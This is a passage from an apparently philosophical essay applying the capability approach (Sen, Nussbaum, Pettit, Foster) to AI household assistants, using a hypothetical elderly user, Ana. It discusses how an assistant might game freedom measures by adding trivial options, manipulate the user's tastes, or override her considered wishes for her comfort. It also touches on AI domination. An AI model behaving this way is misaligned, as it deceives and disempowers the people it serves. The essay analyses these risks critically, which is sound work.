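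The two-stage rule would be particularly useful for an assistant like Ana's, whose logs record whether her bills were paid on time but not whether she could have paid them herself. A developer who started from the data might never think to list that ability. If the developer wrote the ideal list first, they would have to cross the ability out, and other people could see that it had been dropped.

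The criteria cover how to make a list in much more detail than who may make it. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a set of course notes, remarks that Robeyns and Nussbaum work in much the same way in practice, proposing a list to a mostly academic audience, getting feedback and amending it. A language model could also produce an explicit list, a defence of its method, and both an ideal and a feasible version, and so might meet all five criteria without consulting anyone.

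### Does every list take a side?

Even a good procedure does not make the result neutral. Deneulin (2002) argues in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* that policies based on the approach have to be perfectionist, meaning that they must promote a particular conception of the human good. A government that wants to expand capabilities must spend money on some and not on others. If it pays for schools but not for pilgrimages, it has taken a view about what is worth being able to do. The charge applies to Sen as well as to Nussbaum, because he speaks of the lives that people "have reason to value", and this phrase adds nothing unless it excludes some lives.

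Defenders usually reply that a list of opportunities leaves people free not to take them. Nussbaum's example is the Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but can support everyone's right to vote. Compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. Unlike John Stuart Mill, she also declines to call autonomy an ingredient of every good life. She would respect someone who prefers to live under religious authority, or in an authoritarian personal relationship, as long as they are still guaranteed basic opportunities and a way out.

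This reply works better for voting than for cooking. An Amish citizen can still vote after abstaining for forty years, but Ana would lose her cooking skill after two years without using it. She needs practice to keep the opportunity open, and pressing her to practise would be paternalistic in its own way. Full care also gradually weakens the exit option that Nussbaum insists on. If Ana has chosen to let a machine run her life and then changes her mind, she needs to be able to manage without it or find other help.

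The reply also concerns how people use their capabilities, whereas Deneulin's argument concerns which ones a policy promotes. Someone who thinks play is frivolous still pays taxes for the playgrounds. It seems better to admit this and argue publicly for the choice of capabilities. Lowry defends the capability approach along these lines in *Beyond Equality of What*, giving up conventional neutrality and welcoming public debate about the good life. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, likewise denies that every capability theory of politics must follow Nussbaum's kind of liberalism, which tries not to take sides between conceptions of the good life. But Deneulin argues in *Promoting Human Freedoms under Conditions of Inequalities* that where people are very unequal, leaving decisions to political participation may not expand their other freedoms.

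### Putting the list into an AI

If a developer publishes a specification for a household assistant that includes Nussbaum's ten capabilities, anyone can read them, object to them and compare the assistant's behaviour with them. But the list also applies its authors' view of a good life to every household that uses the system, and publishing it doesn't give those households any power over it. *Positive Alignment* cites China, where the law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values that the Communist Party sets.

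Nussbaum has safeguards against imposing her list, but they depend on institutions that software lacks. She keeps the entries abstract so that citizens, legislatures and courts in each country can specify them in their own way. She also separates justifying the list from implementing it. She offers the ten capabilities as a basis for persuasion, and would support military or economic sanctions only in response to crimes against humanity. This separation disappears if an AI system has the list as its objective, because the system acts on the list whether or not it has persuaded anyone.

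Suppose the developer follows Sen and tells the assistant to expand whatever capabilities Ana has reason to value. Someone must work out what those are, and the assistant is the only candidate present every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three interpretations of "reason to value" that Khader and Kosko distinguished in 2019. Each would give the assistant a different job.

On one interpretation, Ana has reason to value cooking if she has thought about it and concluded that it is valuable. The assistant would have to find out what she thinks without steering her. On another, she has reason to value whatever she would value after proper reflection or public deliberation. The assistant would then have to predict the result of a discussion that never took place, and nobody could check the answer. On a third, cooking is valuable whatever Ana thinks of it, and the assistant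 would need its own theory of the good. On the last two interpretations, the assistant decides what counts as a good life for her. It may do so on the first too, since Teng and colleagues found that even brief conversations with a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements.

A fixed list only reduces this problem. Developers already train some models by having an AI grade their answers against written principles. *Positive Alignment* warns that when the principles conflict, the grader becomes a "black-box moral arbiter", and that it is unclear how the grader resolves the conflict. If Ana wants to climb an icy hill with a friend, bodily health counts against it, while affiliation and play count in favour. Nussbaum's list has no rule for such a case, so the assistant would have to supply one.

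### An audit based on Nussbaum's list

Ratti and Graves keep the fixed list but leave the judging to people. They define AI ethics as the study of how AI tools affect Nussbaum's ten capabilities, and concentrate on developers' day-to-day choices beyond what the law requires. An AI tool, like a bicycle, extends a capability only for people with the right abilities and surroundings, and their method relies on these "conversion factors". Auditors should therefore establish which conversion factors users need to benefit from a tool, and then how its design accounts for them.

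Ratti and Graves illustrate this with an American health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used health-care spending as a proxy for medical need. Spending is a reasonable guide to need only among people who can get care, so the designers had assumed a conversion factor that many patients lacked.

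The audit has four steps. The developers document how they built the tool, from defining the problem to validating the model. Software then searches the documents for passages about conversion factors, using terms that an internal auditor has chosen with other experts. Auditors trained in ethics or social science analyse those passages in light of what users need. Finally, they discuss the results with the developers, perhaps in a workshop, and look for ways to improve the design.

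Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to select patients from their health records. Auditors might find that the team assumed everyone owns a freezer and a microwave. The team might have left out scanned records because they have many gaps, and so excluded patients from underserved areas. It might also measure success by home glucose tests, which require knowledge that few patients have. Ratti and Graves define the capability for health as the opportunity to exercise responsibility for one's own health, so providing good meals is only part of what the tool should do.

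They acknowledge that it is unclear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie, and they set none of their own. Auditors can therefore determine that a tool damages a capability, but not whether it has pushed anyone below an acceptable level. For simplicity, they apply the method only to health, although they accept Nussbaum's view that the ten capabilities cannot be traded off against each other. If a tool improved patients' health by taking over all their decisions about food, the auditors would have no worked example to follow. The four steps also give patients no formal role, and developers don't have to adopt the auditors' suggestions.

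The audit would probably miss Ana's loss of her cooking skill, because it takes place after preliminary development and looks for conversion factors that users lack at the outset. Ana starts with everything she needs to benefit from full care. She loses the skill only later, while the assistant is working as its designers intended.

### Many authors of flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026, does not use a fixed list. Its authors come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but write in a personal capacity. They think alignment work has concentrated on preventing harm, and call for systems that also help people flourish in ways they define for themselves. Some users may want an AI that simply follows instructions, but those who want one that holds them to their long-term goals should be free to choose it. If someone else defines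 or enforces those goals, they call this "technocratic imposition".

Many centres of authority would offer users different sets of values, so users would not have to write everything from scratch. Part of the argument for this is that what makes a life good depends on local circumstances and personal trade-offs that no central body can know. The paper therefore expects any central definition of the good life to end in paternalism or authoritarianism. It envisages a market in which developers supply general models and other organisations supply the values to add to them. A parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. Online communities could set norms for the AI systems in their own spaces. Groups could copy and change one another's rules, or leave. Governments might define broad outcomes and license private regulators to check them.

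There are some small precedents for involving the public in deciding how AI should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited about a thousand representative participants to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on them was less biased on various social dimensions and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, where public opinion differed from its policy. OpenAI still made the final decisions, and it rejected some proposals, including custom political content and erotica, as too risky.

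The paper leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing. This matters in its homeschooling example, where the parent chooses the values that the child will grow up with. The paper suggests that developers could start from values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships and agency, and that systems should at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. It concedes that some cultures reject even these, and that nobody can align an AI from a neutral standpoint, which is close to Deneulin's argument. But it sets no thresholds, not even a minimum level of agency that a user must keep. Ana's choice of a package that provided full care would count as user-authored, even though two years later she might be much less able to choose another.

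A designer could combine the proposals by setting minimum levels for a short, fixed list of capabilities and letting the user decide everything above them. This is roughly how Nussbaum expects a just society to work. The child would be entitled to an education that kept other ways of life open, and Ana could choose full care as long as she remained able to reconsider it. Someone would still have to decide how much practical reason is enough, which is the hardest minimum to set and the one that matters most for Ana.

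## How to compare sets of options

An AI told to expand someone's capabilities needs a rule for deciding when one capability set is larger or better than another. Economists have proposed many such rules, usually for menus from which a person will pick one item.

To see how the rules differ, suppose there are three possible arrangements for Ana's dinners. Under "served only", the machine makes her one soup. Under "forty soups", it lets her choose among forty equally good soups. Under "cook or be served", she can have one soup from the machine or cook for herself. On tired evenings she rates any soup from the machine at 8 and cooking at 2, and on energetic evenings she rates any soup from the machine at 3 and cooking at 9.

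### Valuing a set by its best option

The usual method in economics gives a set *A* the value of the best thing in it:

*V*(*A*) = max *u*(*a*), over all options *a* in *A*

Here *u* measures how much the person likes each option. On a tired evening all three of Ana's arrangements are worth 8, so being able to cook adds nothing. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that standard theory would count a consumer as "exactly as well off" if every option except the one they would have chosen became unavailable.

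The rule therefore turns a capability standard back into a satisfaction standard. An AI that knew what Ana would choose could remove every other option without lowering its score, and the score would measure only how much she liked what she got. Even fasting and starving would score the same, because taking food away from someone who was not going to eat it does not lower the score. London and Heidari's no-worsening condition is a version of this rule with several goals instead of one. It protects only a person's best lives, which is why the compulsory cooking lessons satisfied it.

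The rule is hard to dismiss, though, because people can take only one option in the end. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, argues that departures from the rule look ad hoc until someone explains what good the unchosen options do. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, collect several explanations. One is that people may be unsure what they will want later. John Stuart Mill thought that choosing develops a person's faculties, although choosing a good apple over a rotten one hardly exercises them. Robert Nozick thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan of their own. Mill's and Nozick's reasons would apply to Ana even if a machine could predict every choice she made.

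### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

If choice matters for its own sake, it seems natural to ask how much of it a set contains. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for a ranking by freedom alone:

- Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
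- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. It puts *A* at least as high as *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options:

|*A*| ≥ |*B*|

The proof works by swapping options one at a time. By the no-choice axiom, "served" alone ties with "cook" alone. Adding "eat out" to both preserves the tie, so {served, eat out} ties with {cook, eat out}. "Eat out" alone also ties with "order in" alone, so adding "cook" to both shows that {cook, eat out} ties with {cook, order in}. Repeated swaps show that all pairs tie, then all sets of three, and so on for every size. But {cook, eat out} beats {cook}, and adding "order in" to both shows that a set of three beats a set of two. Continuing in this way shows that a larger set always beats a smaller one.

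If we compare sets by counting their options, a choice of forty soups ranks above a choice between cooking and being served, by 40 to 2. If the on-request assistant also offered forty soups, Ana's ability to cook would count as much as a forty-first soup.

Foster relaxes the axioms to find out which is responsible for this result. If adding a second option need only leave freedom no lower than before, the only alternative to counting is a ranking on which all sets tie. If the last axiom also covers only adding options and not removing them, it becomes possible to count up to some cap and ignore the rest. The no-choice axiom is responsible, because it rules out considering what the options are. A cap would limit the reward for padding a menu, but with a cap of five, a menu of five soups would still get the top score. Foster concludes that counting makes sense only if the person comparing the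 sets knows nothing about the quality of the options, which usually isn't the case.

Sen rejects the no-choice axiom with an example that Barberà and colleagues quote. If he wants to walk home, he finds it absurd to say that he is as free when he may only hop on one leg as when he may only walk, even though he has no choice in either case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a tenth brand of washing powder matters less than a vote, and that wiping out malaria expands people's capability without giving them more options, since nobody keeps the "option" of living with malaria. Counting options also makes dangers look like gains, because Ana has one more option if she becomes able to send her savings to a fraudster.

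Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought it naive to rank sets only by size. The philosopher Ian Carter holds that freedom has some value apart from the value of particular options, but this doesn't imply that every option is equally valuable.

One compromise is to rank sets by their best option and count options only to break ties. On a tired evening, the best options in Ana's arrangements all tie at 8, so "forty soups" wins again. It also wins if we count options first and use quality to break ties. A weighted sum of quality and number is more flexible, but with any positive weight on number, a long enough menu will outweigh a difference in quality.

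### Leaving out duplicates and useless options

Another fix is to count kinds of options. Someone who can travel by red car or blue car has less choice than someone who can travel by car or train, although both have two options. A diversity measure must define how different two options are. It might sort options into groups and count the groups, or describe each option by its characteristics and compare the range of characteristics each set covers.

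The result depends on which differences count. If a developer sorts Ana's dinners by ingredients, the forty soups are forty kinds of dinner, while cooking leek soup and being served leek soup are the same kind. If the developer sorts them by who does the cooking, the forty soups count as one kind and cooking as another. The mathematics doesn't determine which description is right. Diversity also differs from value, since hopping home differs more from walking than a slightly different route does, but that doesn't make it a more valuable option.

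Jones and Sugden tried to leave out useless options by asking what a reasonable person in someone's position might want. Barberà and colleagues explain that Jones and Sugden call an option significant if at least one such person would prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. Jones and Sugden also accepted the no-choice axiom, and found that the three principles conflict whenever every reasonable person prefers one option to another.

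If Sen can only hop, adding the option of walking increases his freedom, so {walk, hop} ranks above {hop}. The no-choice axiom ranks all single-option sets equally, so {hop} ties with {walk}. But if he can already walk, adding the option of hopping doesn't increase his freedom, so {walk} ties with {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings imply that {walk, hop} ranks above itself, which is a contradiction.

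Pattanaik and Xu later avoided the contradiction by counting only the options in a set that would be best for some reasonable person. Their rule excludes hopping from {walk, hop}, which leaves one option, the same count as for {hop}. By this measure, someone who could only hop would gain no freedom by becoming able to walk. This is a serious fault for an assistant meant to help people, because much of helping is replacing bad options with good ones.

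### Options as insurance against changing tastes

The economist David Kreps gave unused options a value in 1979 without counting them. In his model, a person chooses a set now and an option from it later, but does not yet know what they will want. As Barberà and colleagues set it out, the value of the set is

*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · max *u*(*a*, *s*)

Each *s* is a taste the person might turn out to have, *p*(*s*) is its probability, and the maximum is over the options in *A*. If Ana is equally likely to be tired or energetic, "served only" is worth ½ · 8 + ½ · 3 = 5.5. "Cook or be served" is worth ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, because she can cook when she is energetic. A choice of forty soups is still worth only 5.5, because none of them is what she wants on an energetic evening.

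Kreps also proved that this formula fits a very wide class of rankings. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and must never put a set below one of its own subsets. If adding *B* to *A* gains nothing, adding *B* must also gain nothing after other options are added to *A*. But the ranking does not determine the true tastes or their probabilities, because different sets of tastes can produce the same ranking. A designer still has to find out what Ana might want.

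The comparison depends heavily on the tastes she might have. If *p* is the probability of an energetic evening, "served only" is worth 8 − 5*p* and "cook or be served" is worth 8 + *p*. Being able to cook therefore adds 6*p*, which falls to zero for an assistant that is certain she will never want to cook. An assistant able to influence her could also make that prediction come true by getting her to stop wanting to cook, which would raise the value of "served only" from 5.5 to 8. Leaving her tastes alone and preserving her skill would score slightly higher, at 8.5, but the assistant might give up that half point if preserving the skill took much effort.

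Foster points out that flexibility is useful only if people learn what they want while they can still act on it. If Ana first misses cooking in the third year of full care, having been able to cook in the first does not help her. The formula also gives the highest score to a machine that keeps both dinners possible, reads her mood each evening and decides for her. Foster deliberately excludes such cases because his rankings measure the opportunities in a set, not the process of choosing from it.

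Barberà and Grodal suggested another reason for flexibility that does not depend on changing tastes. An option may be unavailable when the time comes, as when a restaurant runs out of a dish. Suppose Ana is always tired, the machine breaks down one evening in ten, and going hungry scores 0. "Served only" is then worth 0.9 · 8 = 7.2, and being able to cook raises this to 7.4. The difference is small, but an assistant can't remove it by changing what she wants. It would grow if breakdowns lasted for months or going hungry scored well below zero.

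### Using what people have reason to prefer

Sen argues that how much freedom people have depends on what they have reason to prefer. Foster adapts an example in which one set contains "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" options and another contains "bad", "awful" and "dismal" ones. Counting the options ranks the two sets equally, but everyone would rather choose from the first. Sen accepts that combining capabilities into one measure requires weights and calls the choice of weights "inescapably evaluational".

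Weights alone do not solve the problem of trivial options. Suppose the value of a set is the sum of its options' weights, with 5 for cooking and 0.2 for each soup. "Forty soups" then ranks above "cook or be served", by 8 to 5.2. To prevent this, a soup must get less weight when the set already contains similar ones, so we again have to decide which differences matter.

Somebody also has to set the weights. Besides public reasoning, Ostapiuk (2024), in *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach*, finds a second method in Sen's work, which is to ask how people rank their own preferences. A smoker, for example, might prefer not to want cigarettes. Jones and Sugden use the preferences of reasonable people, which may not include those of the person concerned. An assistant could get different weights for Ana depending on which method it used.

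The weights don't have to be exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sen's proposal to look for judgements that hold across a range of weights. The original comparison between Ana's assistants set two points of contentment against two lost skills. If everyone who has a say thinks each skill is worth between 1.5 and 3 points, the two skills are worth at least 3 points together, so the on-request assistant is better. If the range starts at 0.5, the skills might be worth only 1 point together, and the comparison is unsettled.

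### What an optimiser would do with each rule

The table applies the rules to Ana's three dinner arrangements. It assumes that when she cooks, she makes the same soup the machine would have served.

| Rule | Served only | Forty soups | Cook or be served | An easy way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option, on a tired evening | 8 | 8 | 8 | Remove everything she would not choose |
| Number of options | 1 | 40 | 2 | Add soups |
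| Number of kinds, by ingredients | 1 | 40 | 1 | Vary the recipes |
| Number of kinds, by who cooks | 1 | 1 | 2 | Add other cooks she has no wish to use |
| Flexibility, with equal chances of each mood | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | Steer her towards tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Sum of weights | 0.2 | 8 | 5.2 | Add many options of slight value |

A human official using a crude measure, such as the number of options, might notice that offering forty soups did not serve the measure's purpose. An AI trained to maximise the measure has no incentive to correct for this, and adding soups is much easier than helping an old woman keep her skills. Large sets of options can also make things worse for people who sometimes choose badly.

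*Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 1993) develops a rule that blocks this substitution. It ranks *A* at least as high as *B* if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, *A* contains something at least as good as everything in *B*. "Cook or be served" ranks above "forty soups" because it does as well on tired evenings and better on energetic ones. Adding more soups can't reverse this ranking unless one of them is better than cooking on an energetic evening.

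The rule can rank sets even when the preferences never agree about single options. Foster imagines a film fan who wants dance scenes on some nights and fight scenes on others, and who ranks every pair of films in opposite ways in the two moods. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the one with the most fighting is better than a choice between two films in the middle, whichever mood the fan is in. The rule also doesn't need probabilities, so an assistant can't discount the option of cooking just because it is confident that Ana won't want it.

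This is the most promising repair, but somebody has to decide which preferences to include. If the list has only one preference, the rule becomes best-option valuation, and the pet outcome is acceptable again. If it includes every logically possible preference, each soup might be someone's favourite, so removing any soup counts as a loss. A useful list lies between these extremes, and the assistant must not be able to edit it or persuade Ana to shorten it.

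The rule also leaves many sets unranked. It cannot compare "served only" with being able only to cook, because each is better in one of Ana's moods. An assistant that acted only on clear improvements would often have to ask or do nothing, much as it would under the cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues examined. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought a concept of freedom needed a complete ranking to be useful in practice, and proposed filling the gaps with probabilities, but that makes the score depend on the assistant's predictions again.

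Foster's alternative is to count the conceivable options that a set is certain to match or beat, whatever the person turns out to want. Suppose the conceivable dinners are the forty soups and cooking. A set containing only one soup scores 40, because the soups are equally good, while a set containing only cooking scores 1. The trivial options therefore affect the ranking even when nobody offers them to Ana.

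Adding the preference of someone who enjoys cooking would give some protection to the woman who has disliked it for fifty years, in case she changed her mind. But it would also make the assistant treat the loss of a skill she has never wanted as a harm.

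## Agency freedom, control and dependence on goodwill

The rules for comparing option sets ranked Ana's dinners by how much she would like them. But people also pursue goals that don't benefit them, and some of these matter more to them than what they eat. Suppose a friend of Ana's falls ill in January and Ana wants to sit up with her at night. Ana would worry and lose sleep, and her contentment would drop from 7 to 4. An assistant built to promote only Ana's own good would have a reason to talk her out of going.

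### Well-being and agency

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person and holds that neither can be reduced to the other. Agency covers every goal that a person has reason to adopt, whether or not reaching it would make the person better off. In *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2009), he combines this distinction with the one between achieving something and being free to achieve it, which gives four separate measures of how someone is doing.

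| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Ana eats, sleeps and feels content | Ana could eat, sleep and feel content if she chose to |
| Agency | Ana's friend has company through the night, as Ana wanted | Ana could see to it that her friend had company |

Well-being freedom is the opportunity to achieve one's own well-being. Agency freedom is the opportunity to advance whatever goals one has reason to pursue, including goals that do not benefit oneself. The two overlap, since most people's goals include their own well-being, and failing at their other goals can make them miserable. They can also move in opposite directions. When the authorities in British India released Gandhi from house arrest and let him take part in politics again, his agency freedom grew. He used it to take on hardship for India's independence, and his well-being suffered.

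Sen thinks the right measure depends on who is using it. If a man would rather build a monument to his hero than eat, the state may still have better reason to help him with food than with the monument. It can offer the food without forbidding him to fast, so Sen thinks well-being freedom may be the most useful measure for public policy. From the man's own point of view, agency freedom may matter more. Putting the monument ahead of his health is his decision, unless something like mental illness prevents him from thinking clearly about his priorities. Ana's assistant has much less reason than a state to put her sleep ahead of her friend, because it is not dividing up a public budget.

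Although Wozniak's dog has plenty of well-being achievement, it has little well-being freedom, since it can turn down the steak but can't choose another vet. Whether it lacks agency freedom hardly matters, because a dog has few goals beyond its own comfort and the company of people it likes. For a human in the dog's position, the lack of agency freedom would be the main loss. A generous keeper could give a person a good deal of well-being freedom by offering forty soups, a choice of hobbies and the right to skip meals. The keeper could even supply some agency achievement, for instance by sending a machine to sit with Ana's friend. But Ana would still lack agency freedom if the keeper decided which of her goals to support.

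A designer who tells an AI to expand people's capabilities therefore has to specify which kind of freedom counts. An AI told to expand only well-being freedom would protect Ana's options for looking after herself, and might treat a winter of night nursing as a problem to fix. It is less clear whether a keeper that granted her every wish would also give her agency freedom, because that depends on whether freedom requires control.

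### Benefits that people do nothing to get

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen had exaggerated the importance of people doing things for themselves. Cohen agreed that an evaluation should look at what goods do for people, which lies between the goods they have and the satisfaction they feel. He called this "midfare", but denied that capability was the right name for it, because goods often benefit people who do nothing. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon, 2015) gives Cohen's main examples. Food nourishes a baby that exercises no capability in eating it, and a drip nourishes an unconscious adult. People who live where there is no malaria are healthier for it, even if they had no part in getting rid of the mosquitoes.

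Midfare includes capabilities, the functionings people achieve by their own efforts, and the functionings they receive without effort. Cohen charged that Sen used "capability" for all of midfare when arguing against other standards, but only for the active part when describing a good life. He said this produced an "athletic" picture of human beings. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, compares the life that Cohen thought Sen was recommending to a holiday of early rising, hard walking and brisk swimming, with no lounging.

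Sen answered Cohen that "athleticism was never intended", and that other people's actions can increase someone's freedom. He would rather not be mugged, for example, so he counts the police officer who keeps the street safe as serving his liberty, even though the officer is in control. If Cohen were right, a capability standard would be a poor guide for any assistant, because it would give no credit for a dinner that a machine cooked while Ana was in bed with a fever.

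*The Idea of Justice* develops this into a distinction between direct control, where people bring about a result themselves, and indirect control, where someone else brings it about in line with their preferences. Sen imagines a doctor treating an unconscious accident victim who is known to reject medicines derived from cruel experiments on animals. The doctor believes that one of these medicines would work best. Withholding it would respect the patient's freedom at some cost to their well-being, and giving it would do the reverse, though the patient takes no action in either case.

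Cohen also complained that Sen sometimes described people as free when they had merely been lucky. Sen accepts that luck gives people no power. If the state happens to enforce the religion that someone already practises, that person's wishes have no effect on the policy. But he still considers being able to live as one prefers a freedom of some importance. The Mughal emperor Akbar gave this freedom to many of his non-Muslim subjects by ending religious discrimination, although they could not have stopped him if he had decided otherwise.

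Pettit proposes a stricter test, under which people are free in some matter if their preference is decisive, meaning that they get what they prefer because they prefer it. This can happen without their choosing or even being awake, as when someone acting for them follows their past instructions, or guesses their wishes and expects to be dismissed for guessing wrong. Their preference is also decisive if they put up with an arrangement only because it gives them what they want, and would change it if it stopped doing so.

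This test matters for full care because without it Sen's reply counts too many cases as control. Suppose the full-care assistant predicts Ana's wishes so well that every dinner is the one she would have chosen. She has said nothing and decided nothing, yet on Sen's account she may have indirect control over what she eats. Pettit would ask what would happen if her wishes changed. If the assistant would book a taxi to her sick friend as readily as it makes soup, her preferences determine what it does. If it would find a reason to keep her at home, she has been getting what she wants only because she has wanted what the assistant considers good for her. Both assistants would look the same on ordinary evenings, so a developer would have to test how they respond to considered wishes that go against the user's own comfort.

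### Control as an aim of policy

The political philosopher Begon thinks Sen gave up too much in reply to Cohen. She agrees with Cohen that real freedom requires control, and that people can benefit from things they had no part in bringing about. She thinks these claims would be a problem for the capability approach if capabilities were a complete account of well-being, but she treats capabilities as an account of what a just government should provide. A government can aim to give people control over their lives without claiming that only the things they control are good for them.

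Begon's account of control has three conditions. People must form their choices without coercion, with the relevant facts and after careful thought. Their choices must determine what happens whichever option they choose, so someone with the capability for nourishment must also be able to fast. And their choices must not depend on a third party's permission. Begon also wants people to control which options are available to them, not just what they do with those options.

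She contrasts this with a defence of Sen by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who argues that functionings contribute to well-being only if people endorse them, and that people usually endorse what they have chosen freely. For Olsaretti, endorsing a functioning means only that nobody forces it on you. Begon objects that this makes freedom a means to endorsement. If someone found a more effective means, such as better brainwashing, the reason for leaving people free would disappear. An AI assistant that talks to its user every day might be such a means.

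Begon addresses her argument only to people who already think that governments should respect autonomy, and the assistant Ana buys is not a government. But Begon's separation of well-being from control helps with Ana's case. It lets us count every good dinner under full care as a real benefit and still object to full care because Ana has lost control. That objection doesn't apply to the woman who has disliked cooking for fifty years, provided she chose full care knowing what it involved and can change the arrangement.

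### Volunteers and servants

Sen and Pettit disagree about whether an ability that depends on somebody else's kindness is still a capability. Sen tested this with a case he first published in *Reply* (2001), his response to Pettit and two other commentators. A disabled woman can't leave her house without help. If nobody helps her, she stays in. She can go out whenever she wants if volunteers always help her, or if she has well-paid servants who must obey her.

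Leaving aside the servants' own freedom, Sen credits the woman with much the same capability whether volunteers or servants help her, since she can go out either way. Pettit would say that she is not really free to go out if she relies on volunteers, because they could stop coming.

Pettit's argument starts from a point that Sen accepts. If being free only meant getting what you want, a prisoner who wants to leave could become free by learning to want to stay. Since this is absurd, freedom requires that a preference be decisive whatever its content. Pettit applies the same reasoning to people who depend on a master's favour. If such dependence were compatible with freedom, a servant whose master kept interfering could become free by learning to flatter him, or to mind flattery less. Pettit finds this equally absurd, and concludes that a preference must also be decisive whether or not powerful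 people are feeling generous.

Pettit's main example is an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to spend a fortune on his poorest subjects. The ruler hires excellent teachers, subsidises helicopter travel and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. He doesn't make anyone use these services and will probably go on paying for them. Pettit agrees that the subjects are far better off than before, but denies that they have gained capabilities. He then supposes that they can make the services more secure by fawning on the ruler and his family, which would be wise but which most people would find repellent to watch.

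The same problem arises in a comfortable home. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, discusses Pettit's reading of Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything a woman of her time could do. He forbids her macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. For Pettit, she is unfree because he could restrict her whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere without controlling that power, even if it is never used. Although Nora would probably have reported being satisfied a week earlier, near the end of the play she tells her husband that she came to share his tastes, or pretended to, because he arranged everything to suit himself.

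Sen replied that Pettit had mistaken one aspect of freedom for the whole. He agrees that slaves remain slaves even if their wishes never conflict with their master's. But he thinks freedom from domination should supplement capability, not replace it, because Pettit's view puts the woman who has volunteers in the same category as the woman who can't go out at all. Sen calls the difference between them "momentous". Similarly, he argues that parents who can't set up their own school depend on public policy, but a new school in their district still makes their children freer to get an education. Few people could live without anyone else's help, and Sen doubts that such independence is always what matters most.

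I think Sen is right that the two women differ in a way that any welfare standard must reflect. His argument is weaker where he treats volunteers and public services as much the same. *The Idea of Justice* describes the helpers as either volunteers or people provided by a local social security system. Pettit doesn't regard all public provision as a favour, because he argues that citizens have some indirect control over a democratic government, which has to fear their reaction, answer to campaigners who represent them, and live under its own laws. A woman with a legal right to a helper can complain, sue and vote, so she depends a good deal less on favour than a woman whose neighbours volunteer to help.

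Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach can be used to distinguish volunteers from servants without borrowing Pettit's view. If depending on volunteers undermines the woman's self-respect, she has the capability to go out but lacks another valuable capability, and Nussbaum's list includes the social bases of self-respect. This works if the woman minds depending on volunteers, but someone used to depending on favours might feel no loss. An evaluator would therefore have to consider her position as well as her feelings about it.

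Dependence also affects how people behave towards their carers. Pettit points out that disabled people who desperately need someone's help are unlikely to complain about petty interference, because they can't risk giving offence. Nussbaum also worries that the burden of care can crush the carers. A machine might be better on both counts, because it doesn't get tired or take offence. Begon remarks in a footnote that replacing the servants in Sen's example with machines would avoid the ethical worry about employing servants.

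### An AI that grants every wish

Suppose an AI grants Ana every wish. If she wants soup, it makes soup, and if she wants to nurse her friend, it drives her there. On Sen's account, her capabilities are very extensive. This arrangement also passes the test that full care failed, because her preferences are decisive whatever she wants. Whether they are decisive independently of favour depends on why the AI obeys her, which its everyday behaviour doesn't show.

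| Who helps Ana go out | Can she go out when she likes? | If the helper no longer wanted to help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | |
| Volunteers | Yes | She would stay in |
| A public service she has a right to | Yes | She could complain, sue or vote |
| Paid servants | Yes | She could hold them to their contract or hire others |
| An AI that grants wishes because it is benevolent | Yes | She would stay in |
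| An AI that she can overrule | Yes | She could make it help or replace it |

A benevolent AI is therefore in the same position as the volunteers, however reliable it is. Engineers often hope to build systems that want to help people. In Pettit's terms, such systems improve people's prospects without making them free, just as the ruler does for his subjects while his good mood lasts.

An AI that must obey looks more like the servants, but it also matters whom it must obey. A household assistant usually runs on a company's computers, and the company can change its behaviour, raise its price or withdraw it. Ana might have complete authority over the assistant and none over the company. She could then direct the assistant only for as long as the company allowed it. Even real servants obey her only as far as her money and the courts can make them, so her independence from their goodwill depends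 on institutions outside the house.

Pettit says that independence from favour comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will. Ana's degree of independence depends on her alternatives as well as on the helper. If her skills have lapsed after two years with the wish-granting AI, she depends on its favour more than she did when it arrived, even though it has never refused her anything.

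### Sparrow's objection to a friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow's 2023 argument applies Pettit's idea of domination to humanity as a whole. Luck sets it out in steps. People should want to be free, and if they do, they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist. Most of the dispute is over whether a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.

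Pettit calls interference arbitrary if the person subject to it has no control over it, however kind, sensible or rare it is. Luck illustrates domination with a horse whose rider keeps the reins loose and lets it go wherever it pleases, but leaves its bridle on.

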